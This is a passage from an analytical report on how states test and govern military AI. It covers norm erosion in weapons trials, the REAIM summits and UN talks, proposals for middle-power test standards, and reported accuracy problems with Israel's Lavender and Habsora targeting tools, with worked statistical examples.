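2. Nothing goes visibly wrong, or the errors happen where nobody counts them, and no official or company pays a penalty.
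3. The manufacturer advertises the drone's combat record. A second state buys it without asking for the trial records, and a third cites the purchase to justify shortening its own trials.
4. New contracts ask for 30 trials. Officers who join later have never worked with the old requirement and do not see a shortfall.

Luck makes the second step more likely than it sounds. Suppose the drone really fails in 5% of trials. The chance that it passes 30 independent trials without a failure is

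0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.215.

If five states each test a different drone that is equally bad, the chance that at least one of them gets a clean record is

1 − 0.785⁵ ≈ 0.70.

Manufacturers advertise clean records, so buyers are more likely to hear about the lucky drone than the other four.

The process can stop at any step. A parliament may investigate an accident, or a buyer may insist on seeing the records or running its own trials. Arms sales are therefore weak evidence that a standard has fallen. Bode and Huelss report that Israel, India and Azerbaijan have all operated the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles an area, looks for a target and crashes into it). This shows the weapon spread, but not that India or Azerbaijan accepted less evidence than they would have wanted before.

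### Why a race is a different argument

People often combine this theory with the simpler claim that rivals race each other to cut testing. In a race, two states may both cut their trials because each fears that the other will field its weapon first, even though neither believes short trials are good enough. If the rivalry eases, or each can check that the other is testing, both have a reason to restore the full programme. A changed norm would outlast the rivalry, because the people who write the contracts would regard short trials as normal.

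A race to adopt autonomous weapons could start a change in norms, though. Bode and Huelss expect that once one state gains an advantage from these weapons, others will feel pressure to follow.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) mainly argue that AI companies and some AI-safety organisations have used a supposed race with China to justify weaker risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. They also object to judging military systems by general benchmarks instead of testing them for a particular task. Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, and most of the organisations they criticise are American.

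Their example of a proper threshold is the safety integrity level, which engineers use for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The lowest level allows equipment to fail in up to 10% of the cases where it has to work, and the highest allows up to 0.01%. By the rule for clean trials, testers would need about 30 trials to support the lowest level and 30,000 to support the highest. At ten trials a day, the lowest would take three days and the highest more than eight years, so a state under pressure has a strong incentive to lower the threshold.

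Khlaaf and West link the race to norms by warning that low thresholds in war could set a precedent for policing, energy and border control. The only middle power they accuse of fielding undertested systems is Israel, for its targeting software in Gaza, so they provide little evidence that rivalry has reduced testing among middle powers in general.

### How campaigners apply the argument to middle powers

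Middle powers feature more prominently in work on loitering munitions. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a report produced with the campaign group Article 36, extends their study to these weapons and catalogues 24 of them. In a post for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argued that the use of such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine had set "problematic precedents" for human control. Turkey's Kargu-2, which UN investigators reported in Libya, is among the best known. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament, Watts urged the government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used and to learn from how states operate them.

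Campaigners disagree with this view when it comes to air defence. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 document in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, said that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. PAX, a Dutch peace group, worries more about newer weapons, and its *Increasing Complexity* (2023) gives reasons for treating older defensive systems as easier to control. Users of the older systems are on the spot and know roughly where force will land, and the systems attack simple targets such as incoming shells.

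If PAX is right, air defence is a poor guide to weapons that search for vehicles over a wide area, so the case against middle powers has to rest on the shorter record of loitering munitions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, notes that states have fielded autonomous functions for decades and draws on both kinds of weapon to argue for certification before the military awards a contract.

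### The replies

Some supporters of air defence systems deny that less human control means a lower standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of scholars who favour arms control for robots, suggest that milder forms of control may be enough for certain defensive weapons. Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that limits set before an attack can preserve control and clear responsibility even when nobody supervises the weapon live. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a case where having a person in the loop can make the system less effective.

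One of Bode and Watts's own cases partly supports this. When the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the crew had disregarded correct information from the Aegis system. But if nobody supervises the weapon during an attack, testing it beforehand matters more.

States may also learn caution from failure. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from an air force authority to fire, and the Army called the rate of friendly fire unacceptable. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode said that failures of this kind often led more people to speak up and produced more reports on how the systems worked. But Bode and Watts found no fundamental rethink of automation. Patriot crews got slightly longer training of much the same kind, and a series of tests meant to secure human control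 did not go as planned and changed little. The victims in these cases were allied pilots and airline passengers, whose deaths governments could hardly ignore. States will probably learn less from errors that kill uncounted people in war zones.

Another reply is that great powers set the larger precedents. Sweijs and Romansky note that powerful states have more opportunities to spread their norms. The United States and Russia made 12 of the 28 systems in the air defence catalogue. When South Korea or Israel operates the Patriot, it adopts the role that the American design gives the operator, so middle powers may be passing on a low standard that they did not create. Bode, Huelss and colleagues themselves concentrate on Chinese, Russian and American practice in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*. The reply is weaker for loitering munitions, because Israeli and Turkish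 firms are major suppliers.

Finally, a common practice becomes customary international law only if it is widespread and consistent and states believe that the law requires or permits it. Bode and Huelss concede that the practices they describe fall well short of this, but their claim is about norms, not law. Meanwhile, the stated norm of human control has become more prominent, and Bode, writing for HCSS (2025), describes it as a recognised principle across international initiatives. Critics of the theory can say that the norm is intact and some states are breaking it, while supporters can say that the words have lost their meaning.

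### Telling a breach from a lowered norm

The way a government defends its conduct helps settle this disagreement. In its 1986 judgment on American actions in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that breaks a rule confirms it by appealing to an exception the rule contains. Similarly, a government that says "we tested as much as the emergency allowed" still accepts that it should normally test more. Even an insincere excuse suggests that others expect better, since the government would otherwise have little reason to offer one.

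| Evidence | Points to a breach | Points to a lowered norm |
|---|---|---|
| The government's defence | It denies the facts, pleads an emergency or promises to improve. | It defends the light check as normal practice. |
| Other states' reactions | They protest, investigate or cancel orders. | They cite the case as a precedent or copy the procedure. |
| Contracts and manuals | They still require full testing. | They require less than earlier versions did. |
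| After the war or rivalry | Full testing returns. | Short trials continue. |

Silence from other states fits either column, because they may approve, may not know, or may not want to offend a supplier.

Some cases will stay mixed. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War as a practice that undermined an agreed norm. The rule survived on paper. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways.

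The Patriot record is mixed too. The inquiries and tighter firing rules suggest that the US Army saw the shootdowns as failures, but the minimal reading of "affirmative human decision" looks like a lowered norm. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy fits the right-hand column better than either of these does, because it openly defends accepting more risk for speed.

For a middle power, the most useful evidence would be two contracts for similar weapons, one from before a war and one from after it, showing how many trials each required and who checked the results. Fewer trials in the second contract would suggest a lower standard if the ministry had also accepted a higher failure rate or stopped asking for the rate. Fewer trials alone would not be enough evidence, because better simulation can reduce the need for field trials.

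## The view that middle powers can uphold the norms without Washington

Until 2025 the United States led much of the effort to spread rules for military AI. It followed up its Political Declaration with a meeting of endorsing states and several working groups, but Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this work stopped after the change of administration. In 2026 several authors argued that middle powers could take over the effort.

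Horowitz and Kahn argued in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in February, that other governments should uphold the norms without waiting for the United States. Horowitz had helped shape the American rules by leading the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09. He and Kahn point out that middle powers began the REAIM summits and have hosted all of them. They recommend continuing to invite the United States and China without worrying about how much either takes part. They also want REAIM to take on some of the Political Declaration's capacity-building, meaning practical help for armed forces with little experience of managing AI.

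*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, goes further on testing. It proposes that middle powers agree on "assurance baselines", which are minimum requirements for testing, red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system), auditable records and incident reports. Suppliers could sell a system into shared programmes only if it met these requirements.

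Middle powers have shown that they can keep states meeting and drafting norms. There is much less evidence that the meetings make armed forces test AI systems more carefully.

### Three summits and their texts

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen a debate that diplomats had largely confined to lethal autonomous weapons. Companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside governments. The organisers have not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Delegates met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Each summit ended with a non-binding text.

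The counts for the first two summits come from *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The July figure for the third comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Summit and text | What it asks on testing and oversight | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023: *Call to Action* | More dialogue, in very broad terms | More than 50 states, including the United States and China |
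| Seoul, 2024: *Blueprint for Action* | Legal reviews, care with data, human control over nuclear weapons, and further discussion of test protocols | More than 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, 2026: *Pathways to Action* | Testing requirements in procurement, certification "where appropriate", legal reviews, audit trails and incident reporting | 35 of 85 attending states on the day and 45 by July 2026, without the United States or China |

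China refused the Seoul text mainly because of its wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. The A Coruña text leaves that subject out, and China still did not endorse it.

Support fell, but by less than the first reports suggested. States often endorse such texts late, so comparing the 35 signatures on the day with the final total for Seoul is misleading. By July, 45 states had endorsed the text, about a quarter fewer than the Seoul total. The list has also become more European. Even without counting Turkey, Armenia and Georgia as European, 28 of the 45 states are in Europe. The list includes South Korea and Turkey but not India or Israel.

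Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments wary of joint agreements (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn, 2026). Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies. If transatlantic tension kept states from signing, support could recover when relations improve, but if they were put off by the more concrete policies, every step towards usable rules on testing may mean fewer signatures.

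The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. This describes limits on use better than it describes testing, because an army that tests the vehicle-spotting drone properly gets a better drone whatever its enemy does. But testing takes time, and an army that fears losing a war next month may still skip it.

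### What the A Coruña text adds

In its most useful sentence for testers, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* asks states to tie each system to the uses its tests covered. If a drone was tested only over open country by day, its papers should record that, so that a commander who wants to fly it over a town at night knows that no test covered that use. The Pentagon's 2020 reliability principle makes a similar link. South Korea left that link out of its 2025 submission to the UN but accepted it at A Coruña.

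The text also says that testing requirements belong in policy, doctrine and procurement, and that the strictness of certification should be proportionate to a system's benefits and risks. It calls for users to take part in a system's development and testing, and for training before operational use. It says governments should update risk assessments as the system and its surroundings change, keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct what went wrong, and consider naming a chief responsible AI officer or equivalent. It also warns that rapid advances, up to artificial superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking systems.

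This wording is in several respects more specific than that of the American-led Political Declaration of 2023, which does not mention certification or incident reporting, but support for the norm has shrunk since then.

But the text "invites" states, companies and others to "promote" robust testing and "consider" risk assessments "as applicable". It sets no standard for passing a test and does not specify who should test a system, who may reject it or who should publish the results. Spain could put its drone into service after it failed its trials without breaching anything Spain endorsed. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, by contrast, binds the department's staff and names the officials who must approve most autonomous weapons.

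### The talks at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Resolution 79/239 of 2024 asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the resolution a landmark because it took the UN's debate beyond autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General's report, in August 2025, recommended a dedicated process on military AI, but Resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted that December, provided for only three days of informal talks in Geneva.

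The United States backed the 2024 resolution but voted against the new one in committee in October 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" that would control its forces. Russia also voted against it, and China voted in favour.

American officials did not attend the talks of 15 to 17 June 2026, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Most states there wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Russia said it could accept a process that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It also called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

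The meeting ended without agreement on what should come next, except that more exchanges would be useful. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) complain that delegates paid little attention to human rights law or to the companies that build the systems. They also note that Israel and most of the large technology firms in the field took no active part. The absence of companies is a serious weakness for testing, because an agreement among diplomats does not by itself give a ministry the right to inspect a supplier's model. Joris and colleagues left the next step to the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

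UNIDIR has done slower and less visible work alongside these meetings. It ran five regional consultations before the Seoul summit and five more in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, some of them partly online. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* reports that states in every region described progress since 2024, such as new defence AI strategies and better practice in procurement and legal review. These are self-reports, so they are weak evidence that practice changed. Afina also found large gaps in expertise, data and equipment. Many governments preferred to negotiate inside the UN rather than in a forum such as REAIM.

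Separate, older talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what their expert group should do next. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) could not establish from the public record whether binding negotiations would begin. News of a decision to start drafting rules came afterwards.

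These talks are a poor example of managing without Washington because they require consensus, so any party, including the United States, can block the final text. Rules on autonomous weapons would also probably not cover a drone that only marks vehicles for a soldier, though they would cover one that attacks vehicles by itself.

Large majorities are easier to gather for talks than for detailed commitments. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports support from more than three times as many states as are on the A Coruña list, but a General Assembly vote does not oblige a government to change how it tests weapons.

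### The sceptics in Singapore

RSIS has raised the most detailed doubts about REAIM, and they concern what the summits produce more than who attends. In January 2025 RSIS argued that the Seoul text had no guidance on implementation, no institution to carry it out and no funding. Few countries can conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and the text did not provide for helping the others learn how.

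A second commentary, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), appeared three weeks after A Coruña, by which time 40 states had endorsed the new text. It compares that text with the advice of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government had set up. The states adopted two of the commission's five core recommendations: anchoring military AI in law and ethics, and national policies that keep humans responsible. They left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS had noted a year earlier that the last two were missing. The commentary suggests that states were wary of paying for new bodies.

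RSIS also doubted whether a fourth summit would take place, but in June Kenya announced that it would host one in April 2027, the first in Africa. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the meeting would concentrate on putting responsible AI into practice (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). The organisers of the A Coruña summit had similarly promised "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" (Just Security, 2026, *Artificial Urgency*), but the summit produced another, better list of principles.

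The commentary agrees with Horowitz and Kahn that the REAIM summits began as a middle-power project and that middle powers can sustain them without the superpowers. Just Security is more doubtful about this history and calls the United States a key founder of the initiative. It adds that no major military power is now strongly engaged and that much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. If that is right, a state can endorse every paragraph from A Coruña and still depend on an American supplier for the evidence it needs to apply them.

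### Could chip-making states insist on better tests?

Ariga replies that this dependence runs in both directions. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and computer chips, exists because the United States cannot make everything it needs. The Netherlands dominates the supply of advanced chip-making equipment, and Japan and South Korea process materials and design chips. Ariga wants these states to make access to shared computing, supply chains or joint projects conditional on meeting common test requirements. Governments would then deal with safety before anyone builds the weapon, when changes are cheaper.

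Ariga also explains that allied forces that build their AI around American platforms come to depend on American updates and on American judgments about what counts as tested. European users of the F-35 fighter already worry that Washington could ground their aircraft by withholding software. With AI, an ally might receive an update that has not passed the legal reviews or risk assessments the ally publicly supports, and have no practical way to refuse it.

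Ariga's remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis. Ariga gives no example of a government using its place in the supply chain to obtain test records. Threatening to withhold chip-making equipment over false alarms in a recognition model would be disproportionate, and the Pentagon would probably not believe the threat. The United States also leads Pax Silica, and its January 2026 strategy prioritises speed.

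Ariga's main evidence of leverage is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the commentary, American forces kept using Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Iran after the official ban. That suggests the Pentagon found the model hard to replace, but it does not show that the company, let alone an allied government, gained any say in how the Pentagon tested the model.

A narrower version of the proposal looks more practical. Middle powers could apply common test requirements to the systems they buy and build together, without trying to impose them on the Pentagon. An American firm that wanted their contracts would have to meet those requirements, just as American carmakers have to meet foreign safety rules to sell abroad.

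### Certification as a source of influence

Governments might test military AI more carefully if doing so brought them influence as well as better weapons. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that careful testing can bring influence to "technological swing states", countries with real technical ability and ties to both the United States and China.

Tran argues that even full access to a large model's internal values may not reveal why it gave a particular answer. Tools meant to explain the answer work after the fact, and different tools can give contradictory explanations of the same one. Commercial competition and military secrecy also give developers reasons to disclose little. Tran concludes that people who need to trust a model will rely on procedures such as certificates, audits and compulsory disclosure. The comparison is with medicine, where regulators approve drugs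 whose workings nobody fully understands, because clinical trials and later monitoring show what the drugs do.

The United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's systems or promises, so whoever runs trusted procedures gains authority. A third state with a good reputation could certify systems for both, or restate one side's requirements in terms the other accepts. Tran calls this brokerage and gives South Korea, Singapore and India as examples.

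**South Korea** delays and hedges. According to industry forecasts, it would make more than 60% of the world's memory chips in 2025, and over half of its chip exports in 2024 went to China. When Washington restricted exports of chip-making equipment in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Seoul's bargaining power came from its factories rather than from certificates. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers, and this fragility is a further reason to doubt that Seoul could use its chips to demand better test records.

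Singapore fits the theory best. It published a framework for governing civilian AI in 2019 and has updated it since, and its certificates and audits connect international principles, technical standards and South-East Asian data rules. Industry groups have adopted the framework as a template. The clearest test of the argument would be whether Washington or Beijing has relied on a Singaporean certificate to trust the other's system, and Tran does not show that either has.

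As chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2023, India moved discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar wording in later negotiations. But this influence was over language, and does not show that India could certify anything. India's insistence on national jurisdiction may also make it reluctant to accept another state's certificate or to ask others to accept its own.

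All three cases concern civilian AI, chips or diplomacy, and none concerns a weapon test. The paper includes no state that held a similar position and failed to gain influence, so readers cannot tell how much the position matters. Tran acknowledges that the cases are selective and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence.

Brokering between rivals would be hardest in military AI. To certify an American drone for China, or a Chinese drone for the United States, Singapore's testers would have to examine a weapon whose weaknesses the other side badly wants to know, and neither government would allow that. Certificates are more useful among states that buy similar equipment and expect to fight on the same side, or at least not against each other. Even there, foreign ministries would have little reason to trust Seoul's certificates until it published its AI standards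 and separated its quality agency from its weapons buyer.

### What a working group on testing could do without sharing secrets

In 2025 RSIS suggested that each of the five REAIM co-hosts at the time (Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) lead a working group on one subject. Testing would be a good first choice, because much of the work needs no classified information. The A Coruña text encourages states to share methods for legal reviews and risk assessment "where consistent with national security". That passage does not mention test methods, though its general reference to "frameworks, guidelines" could cover them.

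The group's easiest job would be to agree on terminology. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, want a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. In testing, small differences in definition can produce large differences in results. For example, one army may count every video frame as a trial, while another counts each flight as one.

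Once the group had agreed on the terms, it could write a standard test record stating the software version, the conditions, the number of independent trials, the number of failures and who did the testing. Governments could publish the blank form and keep the completed ones secret, or show them only to partners. If several ministries required the same form in their contracts, any supplier selling to all of them would have to fill it in. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* similarly gives buyers five governance questions to ask before signing a contract for military AI.

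The group could also check the testers. Suppose it gives an openly available recognition model to five national laboratories and asks each to film 1,000 civilian vehicles under the same agreed conditions. If the model wrongly marks 2% of such vehicles as tanks, each laboratory should find about 20 errors. Chance alone would usually produce between 11 and 29, because the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4,

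and 95% of results fall within about two standard deviations of the average. A laboratory that reports 60 errors is measuring something else. It may have filmed at dusk or counted one bus several times. The exercise would find that mistake without revealing anything about a real weapon.

States that buy the same system could also pool their results. If three armies each complete 100 independent trials without a failure, each can claim only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Their combined 300 trials would support a claim that it is below about 1%. This works only if they tested the same version under comparable conditions. They would have to share their results, but not designs or source code.

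Incident reports are more sensitive because some would help an enemy as well as other users. The group could circulate reports of procedural errors widely, for example that a model confused buses with troop carriers after an update and nobody had retested it on the old recordings. It could share specific weaknesses, such as a paint pattern that makes the model miss tanks, only with trusted partners.

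The unofficial talks that produced the 22 testing practices of 2024 are a precedent for this kind of cooperation. At each of its 2025 consultations, UNIDIR gave participants a fictional crisis, so nobody had to discuss a real system. It asked what assurance they would want before buying AI for electronic warfare, swarms of reconnaissance drones and decision support, and Afina used the answers to compare priorities across regions.

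These measures would make poor testing easier to recognise, but they would not stop a minister from ignoring the form or fielding a drone that had failed its tests. A buyer who received a record of ten flights, all by day and all on an earlier version of the software, would know to ask for night flights and tests of the current version.

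## Can combat experience replace testing? Israel

Israel has used military AI in combat on a larger scale than most other middle powers but publishes almost nothing about how it tests these systems. Its forces often see how a system performs within hours of deploying it. If that experience can replace designed trials, the lack of published test records matters much less than it would for a country at peace.

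Israel's approach to military AI implies that combat experience can replace testing, though no Israeli official is publicly known to have claimed this. Developers work close to the front line, and the published tasks of the new defence AI bodies are about building and using systems.

### Who builds and runs Israel's military AI

*Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023) found that nobody was in overall charge of Israel's military AI as of May 2023. The intelligence units 8200 and 81 built their own tools, as did LOTEM, a technology unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). One army project warned soldiers near Gaza of anti-tank missiles, and another flagged suspicious video for observers on the Syrian border. The defence ministry's research directorate, DDR&D, worked with companies and universities.

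Israel's Ministry of Defense added an AI and Autonomy Administration to its Directorate of Defense Research and Development (DDR&D) at the start of 2025. According to the ministry's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025), it leads research, development and "force build-up" for all the services. The announcement mentions no role in approving or rejecting systems. The administration works alongside older ones for missile defence, satellites and drones, according to CTech's *Israel will deploy units combining human fighters with autonomous tools*. Greenberg (2025) gives a shortage of soldiers as one reason for creating it. Israel had called up about 360,000 reservists, and officials hoped to fight with fewer people.

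Eyal Zamir, who set up the administration as the ministry's director general, is now the IDF's chief of staff and is creating a counterpart inside the military. In September 2026 he said that a branch for unmanned systems and AI would open by early December (CTech, *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*). On 2 December he was still speaking of efforts to create it, according to Sky News Arabia. The army is also forming a robotics brigade, which *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (Ben Kimon, 2026) mentions briefly. *New AI Division In IDF* (Egozi) describes a division that merges many existing AI projects.

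Israel's best-known AI tools came from military intelligence, not from these new bodies. In 2019 the army created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to find targets faster. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, quotes former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that analysts had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. A member of the division told the magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". If so, the division had little reason to look hard for its own mistakes.

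### What is public about testing, and what is secret

Israel has no public equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, no published standard for testing military AI and no published test results. Dolinko and Antebi found in 2023 that neither the IDF nor the defence ministry had disclosed a position on AI ethics or on whether software must be able to explain its output. The defence budget was classified, and not all members of parliament could see it.

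In a 2025 submission to the UN, Israel listed measures that states should take, including legal reviews, care by the staff involved, oversight by senior officials and "appropriate measures" throughout a system's life. Much of the wording matches the American-led Political Declaration, which Israel has endorsed. But the Declaration also calls for testing, well-defined uses and a way to switch systems off, none of which is on Israel's list. Israel presented the list as a selection of basic principles, so it was not necessarily rejecting the rest.

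The lawyers who would review a new weapon belong to the Military Advocate General's Corps, whose International Law Department also advises on targeting. Sources disagree about whether Israel conducts such reviews. Buchan says that it does so as a matter of policy, and *Compliance by Design V*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, also cites Israeli statements on reviewing new weapons. *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers and jurists, says that the United States conducts such reviews and Israel does not. Israel publishes no reviews that would show which account is right.

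It is even less clear whether lawyers reviewed the targeting software. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that some military AI fits none of the categories that reviews traditionally cover. The Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* argues that the IDF's tools are a new means of warfare and need a review, "should Israel decide" to hold one. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contends that the tools could pass a formal review anyway, because the problem is the speed and scale of their use. Reviewers therefore have good reason to set conditions, as Goussac and Liivoja recommend. For a targeting tool, these might specify what evidence an analyst must examine before accepting a suggestion.

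### Israel's case in its own terms

Israel's first advantage is fast feedback. Dolinko and Antebi describe a small country where companies, defence officials and the battlefield are close together and people know one another. Reservists move between technology firms and military units, so an engineer may use the same kind of software on duty that she writes in her civilian job. Users can report a fault to someone able to fix it without going through a large bureaucracy.

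Combat also includes conditions that a test range can only imitate, such as an enemy who is really trying to deceive the system and operators who have not slept. Israel's use has been extensive. In December 2025 Yaron Sarig, who heads the ministry's AI and autonomy work, said that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems in what he called the "first robotics war".

The case for replacing testing with combat experience is strongest where failures are easy to see. If an interceptor misses a rocket, radar shows it within seconds. If jamming brings down a drone, its operator loses the video feed. Engineers can count such failures, change the software and see whether the count falls.

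Israel relies on people to check the output of its targeting tools. The IDF (2024) describes two of these tools in a statement it last updated in October 2026. Habsora ("the Gospel") suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to examine. Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups. A binding procedure requires an analyst to examine each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target. A commander then weighs the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to strike.

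The IDF adds that these tools cannot be the sole basis for a target "regardless of how accurate they are". The IDF therefore relies on the analyst, rather than a test score, as the safeguard. This position is coherent, because a tool that is wrong one time in ten can still be useful if somebody catches the errors. But the analyst's check then needs testing at least as much as the software does.

Israel also told the UN that AI may "advance adherence" to the laws of war. An analyst who can see all the intelligence about a building at once is less likely to overlook a report that it is a school. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* attributes talk of an IDF assassination factory to misunderstandings of how armed forces work and what AI tools can do. In late 2023 the IDF said the Gospel was helping to reduce civilian casualties, while critics in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to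 find targets in Gaza* (2023) called it unproven at best. The IDF has not published a comparison of errors with and without the tool, which it would need to support its claim.

### What the investigations reported, and the denials

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), also a joint investigation with Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the Gaza war that began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The system marked people above a threshold as potential targets, and at its peak it had marked 37,000.

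The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen each name. One officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings had no women. B. also said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. Another source said the training data had labelled some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

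Checking each of 37,000 names for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 100 analysts about 46 eight-hour days. A proper check was possible, but it would have slowed the bombing considerably.

The Gospel marks buildings where the army believes militants operate. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looked at each of its targets but did not need to spend long on them. Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported 20-second reviews and systems that the military routinely ran at confidence levels as low as 80%.

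The IDF rejects the main claims. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and said it uses no AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said its procedures require an individual assessment of each target.

The accounts conflict partly because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they say they did under pressure. A 20-second look might count as human approval, but it is hardly the independent examination the IDF says it requires.

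The accounts contradict each other on other points. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said that staff chose the threshold. He may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist. The IDF has also changed how it describes Habsora. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF now says the system only suggests what analysts should examine.

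The officers' testimony is detailed and unflattering to them, but it is anonymous, and much of it concerns the first weeks of the war. One officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after a week or two. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF prioritised speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

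### What 90% accuracy would mean

If Lavender flagged 37,000 people and 10% of the flags were wrong, it flagged about 3,700 people wrongly. The sample makes this figure uncertain. Suppose the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors. The standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) ≈ 0.017,

so the 95% range for the error rate runs from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. With 900 names the range would be about 3,000 to 4,400.

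These figures do not measure deaths. The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender flagged, and strikes on correctly identified militants in their homes also killed relatives and neighbours.

A bigger sample would narrow the range, but it would not fix more serious problems. The 90% accuracy rate may not apply to all 37,000 people flagged, because the number flagged rose whenever the army lowered the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold flagged 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, for 2,000 errors. Suppose a lower threshold then added 17,000 people who resembled known militants less closely, 30% of them wrongly, for another 5,100 errors. The total would be 7,100 errors, or 19% of the list, even though the original sample had correctly measured the error rate at the strict threshold.

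Another figure in +972 Magazine's reporting gives some reason to suspect this. If 90% of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were militants, it had found 33,300, but Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad may explain the difference, but the system would still have had to find nearly everyone in both groups. It seems more likely that the longer list used a looser definition of "operative", as B. described.

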